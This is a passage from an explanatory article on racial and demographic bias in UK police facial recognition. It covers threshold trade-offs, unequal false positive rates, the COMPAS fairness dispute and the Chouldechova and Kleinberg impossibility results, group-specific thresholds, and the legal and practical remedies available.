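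With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, a loss of 42 in every 100 searches. At the recent rate of 291,341 searches a year, that is about 122,000 searches. The fall doesn't show how many of the lost leads were true. If the right person was among the results in only two of the 42 searches, the higher threshold saved officers from looking at 40 sets of strangers, but if the number was 30, it left 30 suspects unidentified. The figures also leave out any search that lost the right face but still returned a wrong one.

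In the laboratory test, which used good pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches. So if all 56 possible matches had been true and the police pictures had been as good as the volunteers', about 52 should have stayed above the higher threshold, but only 14 did. Either most of the lost leads were false, or police pictures are so poor that many true matches get low scores. The police could find out which by rerunning the searches at both thresholds in cases where other evidence, such as DNA, later identified the suspect. Cases solved through face searches would be less useful, since the lower threshold helped to select them.

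Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. The answer could be no if most of the lost leads were false, because much of the technology's apparent usefulness would not have been real.

The Home Office's main defence is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer both look at any match and must find other evidence before acting on it. The department also says the bias appears only "in a limited set of circumstances", that police have reissued their training and guidance, and that it has bought a better algorithm. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

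An absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Wrongful arrest reports leave out people whom police question and release. According to CaraComp, inspectors found in November 2026 that forces don't always record their searches and that human checks sometimes failed. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but called this "more by luck than design". The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

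### Why false flags fall unevenly

A group can have a high false positive rate because its innocent members tend to get higher scores. This happened in the laboratory test, since the testers knew that none of the people in the 3,914 searches was in the database. When scores differ slightly between groups, a higher threshold tends to increase the ratio between their false positive rates but shrink the difference in percentage points. Suppose non-targets' scores follow a bell curve in both groups, and the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the average in one group and 2.5 above it in the other. The false positive rates are 0.13% and 0.62%, so one is nearly five times the other. If the threshold is lowered by two standard deviations, the rates become 16% and 31%, and the ratio is less than two.

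Differences in base rates can have a similar effect even if the evidence is equally good for everyone. Suppose a system flags anyone whose probability of being a target is at least 50%. In a group where 20% are targets, a person starts with odds of 1 to 4, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough for a flag. In a group where 10% are targets, the ratio must be 9. A larger share of innocent people will reach a ratio of 4 than a ratio of 9, so the group with more targets has the higher false positive rate. The base rates may also be wrong. Arrest records, for example, partly reflect where the police choose to patrol.

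People can also differ in how closely they are watched. In Pollanen's model, described earlier, an innocent person matches five of 1,000 suspicious attributes on average, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. If innocent people in a heavily monitored area match seven on average, their chance of a false flag rises from 0.0226% to 0.57%. A 40% increase in average matches makes false flags about 25 times as common, although nobody in the area is more likely to be guilty.

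Pollanen gives an example of two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people each, screened on 100 attributes with a threshold of three matches. Residents of the first have a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and residents of the second have a 2% chance. The first neighbourhood gets about 1,400 false alerts and the second about 32,300. In Pollanen's illustrative census data, one subgroup made up 2% of the people but accounted for 17% of the false alerts at a threshold of eight.

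Pollanen concludes that adjusting thresholds cannot remove such disparities, and that only equal monitoring can. This is right about the ratio of false positive rates if everyone faces the same threshold. For groups averaging seven and five matches, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 increases that ratio from 25 to about 130. But it also reduces false flags in the more exposed group from about 5,700 per million people to 44, which surely matters more to the people in that group. And if the threshold were 18 for the more exposed group and stayed at 15 for the other, the more exposed group's false positive rate would fall to 0.036%, close to the other's 0.0226%. The system would then miss more targets in the more exposed group. If targets average 22 matches in that group and 20 in the other, it would catch 83% of them in the more exposed group, compared with 90% in the other.

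Exposure also matters for face searches, because the software can only return people whose photographs the police hold. Black people are about 4% of the population of England and Wales but about 10% of arrests in the figures the laboratory used. Even an unbiased algorithm would therefore put a larger share of innocent Black people at risk of a false match.

### Equal precision, unequal false positive rates

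The best-known dispute about fairness in screening concerns COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims can be true. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk labels are equally reliable for both will often have to produce different false positive rates.

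To see why, start from the formula for precision, v = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f], where b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Solving it for f gives

f = t × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v].

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2016). If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the only thing left on the right that can differ is the base rate. Suppose the precision is 50% and the true positive rate 60% in both groups, but 20% of one group are targets and 10% of the other. In 1,000 people from each group:

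| | Base rate of 20% | Base rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Innocent people | 800 | 900 |
| Innocent people flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. The operator can equalise the false positive rates, but then the true positive rates or the precision will differ between the groups. If both groups have a false positive rate of 6.7% and a precision of 50%, the system catches 27% of the targets in the first group and 60% in the second. If both have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second.

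Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), with no threshold involved. They considered three requirements: that probabilities are calibrated within each group, that targets get the same average probability in both groups, and that non-targets do too. Call the average for targets y and the average for non-targets x. Calibration means that the average probability over a whole group equals its base rate, so

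by + (1 − b)x = b, and therefore b / (1 − b) = x / (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, b must be the same too, except when prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). In that case, the last fraction is 0/0 and b can be anything.

An operator with an imperfect system and unequal base rates has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Precision matters to an officer deciding how far to trust a flag, and it should be similar across groups if the officer will treat all flags alike. An innocent person has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is that person's chance of being flagged. Critics of equalising false positive rates argue that these rates depend on a group's mix of easy and hard cases as well as on how the system treats each person. For example, adding a thousand obviously harmless people to a group would lower its false positive rate without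 helping anybody already in it.

The conflict comes from unequal base rates, but the gap in the Police National Database came from the scores. The laboratory measured false positives only among people who were not in the database, so base rates had no effect on the result. A better algorithm can reduce the gap without making any other error more common, so the conflict does not excuse it.

### Raising the threshold for everyone

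Raising the threshold for everyone is the simplest remedy, and the one the police chiefs first chose. It doesn't require the police to know anybody's race. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the overall false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2%, while the true positive rate fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The remaining differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. The National Physical Laboratory also found no significant differences between groups in its test of Corsight's live system at the two highest of the three thresholds it considered.

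But raising the threshold affects groups differently. Suppose that, for each group, police run 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not. For Black women, going from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents 87 false positives and loses 14 true matches. For white men, it prevents none and loses 18. At 0.90, false positives disappear but true match rates become unequal, with the software finding 99% of Asian men and 83% of Black men. A missed match may benefit the suspect but not the victim, who often comes from the same community.

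Police object that a higher threshold loses useful leads, but their objection would be much stronger if forces had counted how many leads were true. If a missed suspect is five times as bad as a false lead, for example, raising the threshold is worthwhile only if it removes more than five false leads for each true lead it loses. The published figures don't show whether it would.

### A different threshold for each group

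The test results suggest that group-specific thresholds could do better than a single one. If the software had used 0.85 in searches for Asian people and Black women, and 0.80 for everyone else, every group would have had a false positive rate of at most 1.2% and a true positive rate of at least 98%. With 0.85 for everyone, the highest false positive rate is the same, but the true positive rate for Black men falls to 95.3%.

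In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed using different thresholds for different groups to equalise their error rates. The following year, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues objected that if the risk estimates are accurate, separate thresholds would flag one person and spare another with the same risk, which a single threshold avoids.

That objection is a good one for calibrated probabilities, but similarity scores are not probabilities. At a threshold of 0.80, a returned face multiplies the odds that the person is in the database by about 10 in a search for a Black woman and by roughly 1,000 in a search for a white woman. If half of the people searched for are in the database, a result is right about 91% of the time for Black women and 99.9% for white women. A single score threshold therefore sets a much lower standard of evidence for Black women. Using different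 score thresholds could hold everyone to the same standard.

The practical objections are harder to answer. The police don't know who is in the picture, so an officer or another algorithm would have to guess the person's race from what may be a blurred image. The categories would also have to be fairly narrow. A single threshold for all Black people would lose true matches for Black men mainly to fix a problem that affects Black women, and younger people have higher false positive rates than those over 41. But the test included only 60 Black women, so any estimate of the right threshold for young Black women would be based on very few people.

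Some of these problems go away if the threshold depends on the face instead of the group. The software can compare a suspect's picture with pictures of a few thousand strangers known to be innocent and measure how high the scores are. A face that resembles many strangers then needs a higher score to count as a match. This method requires no racial labels, but it takes more computing and still needs a varied set of strangers.

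Group-specific thresholds are also legally risky. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, and a public agency that sorts people by race has to meet the courts' most demanding constitutional standard. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets a public body defend a neutral rule with unequal effects by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but there is no such general defence for direct racial discrimination. Someone who became a suspect under the lower threshold could argue that a person of another race with the same score would have been left alone. The police could answer that the same score is stronger evidence in one group than in the other, but they might lose.

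Using the same threshold for every group also carries legal risk. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their decisions affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased. The government now plans a specific law on police use of such technology, with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

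### Better algorithms and better pictures

A more accurate algorithm could reduce false positives for every group without losing true matches, so hardly anyone opposes it in principle. When the laboratory tested the Police National Database's algorithm, the database was using version 5.5 of the software although 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec, which makes the software, says its upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim would be easy to test on the same pictures.

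The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* notes that the perfect results mentioned earlier, from the laboratory's test of Idemia's algorithm, held for every group. In its *Summary* (2025) of that test, the Home Office promises to monitor accuracy and fairness once the algorithm is in use.

A test this small can miss false positives that could occur in a database of 19 million photographs. If different pictures of one person tend to succeed or fail together, finding no false positives among 60 Black women shows with 95% confidence only that their false positive rate is below about 5%. The wide range of thresholds that produced no errors is more reassuring than the lack of false positives, because it means true and false matches had clearly different scores. Blurred pictures could still bring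 the scores closer together.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026 and to have it in service that year. It isn't clear whether police had switched to it by late 2026. In November the inspectors still described software that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but their figures covered searches only up to March.

Even the best algorithms can have very different false positive rates for different groups. According to research cited by CaraComp, the most accurate system as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often among women over 65 from West Africa as among men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. That ratio could still be harmless if both rates were tiny, so buyers need to see the rates as well.

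Better photographs would help too. A review in Scotland found that a "sizeable portion" of images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The review recommended improving the resolution of custody images before Scotland joins the new national service. Sharper custody images should raise the scores of true matches, which would let police use a higher threshold and lose fewer leads, but they can't do much to make up for a poor picture from a crime scene.

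A better algorithm also does not change who is exposed to false matches. The inspectors found that police forces were keeping custody photographs they should have deleted. Anyone in those photographs can still be falsely matched, and deleting the photographs would end that risk at any threshold.
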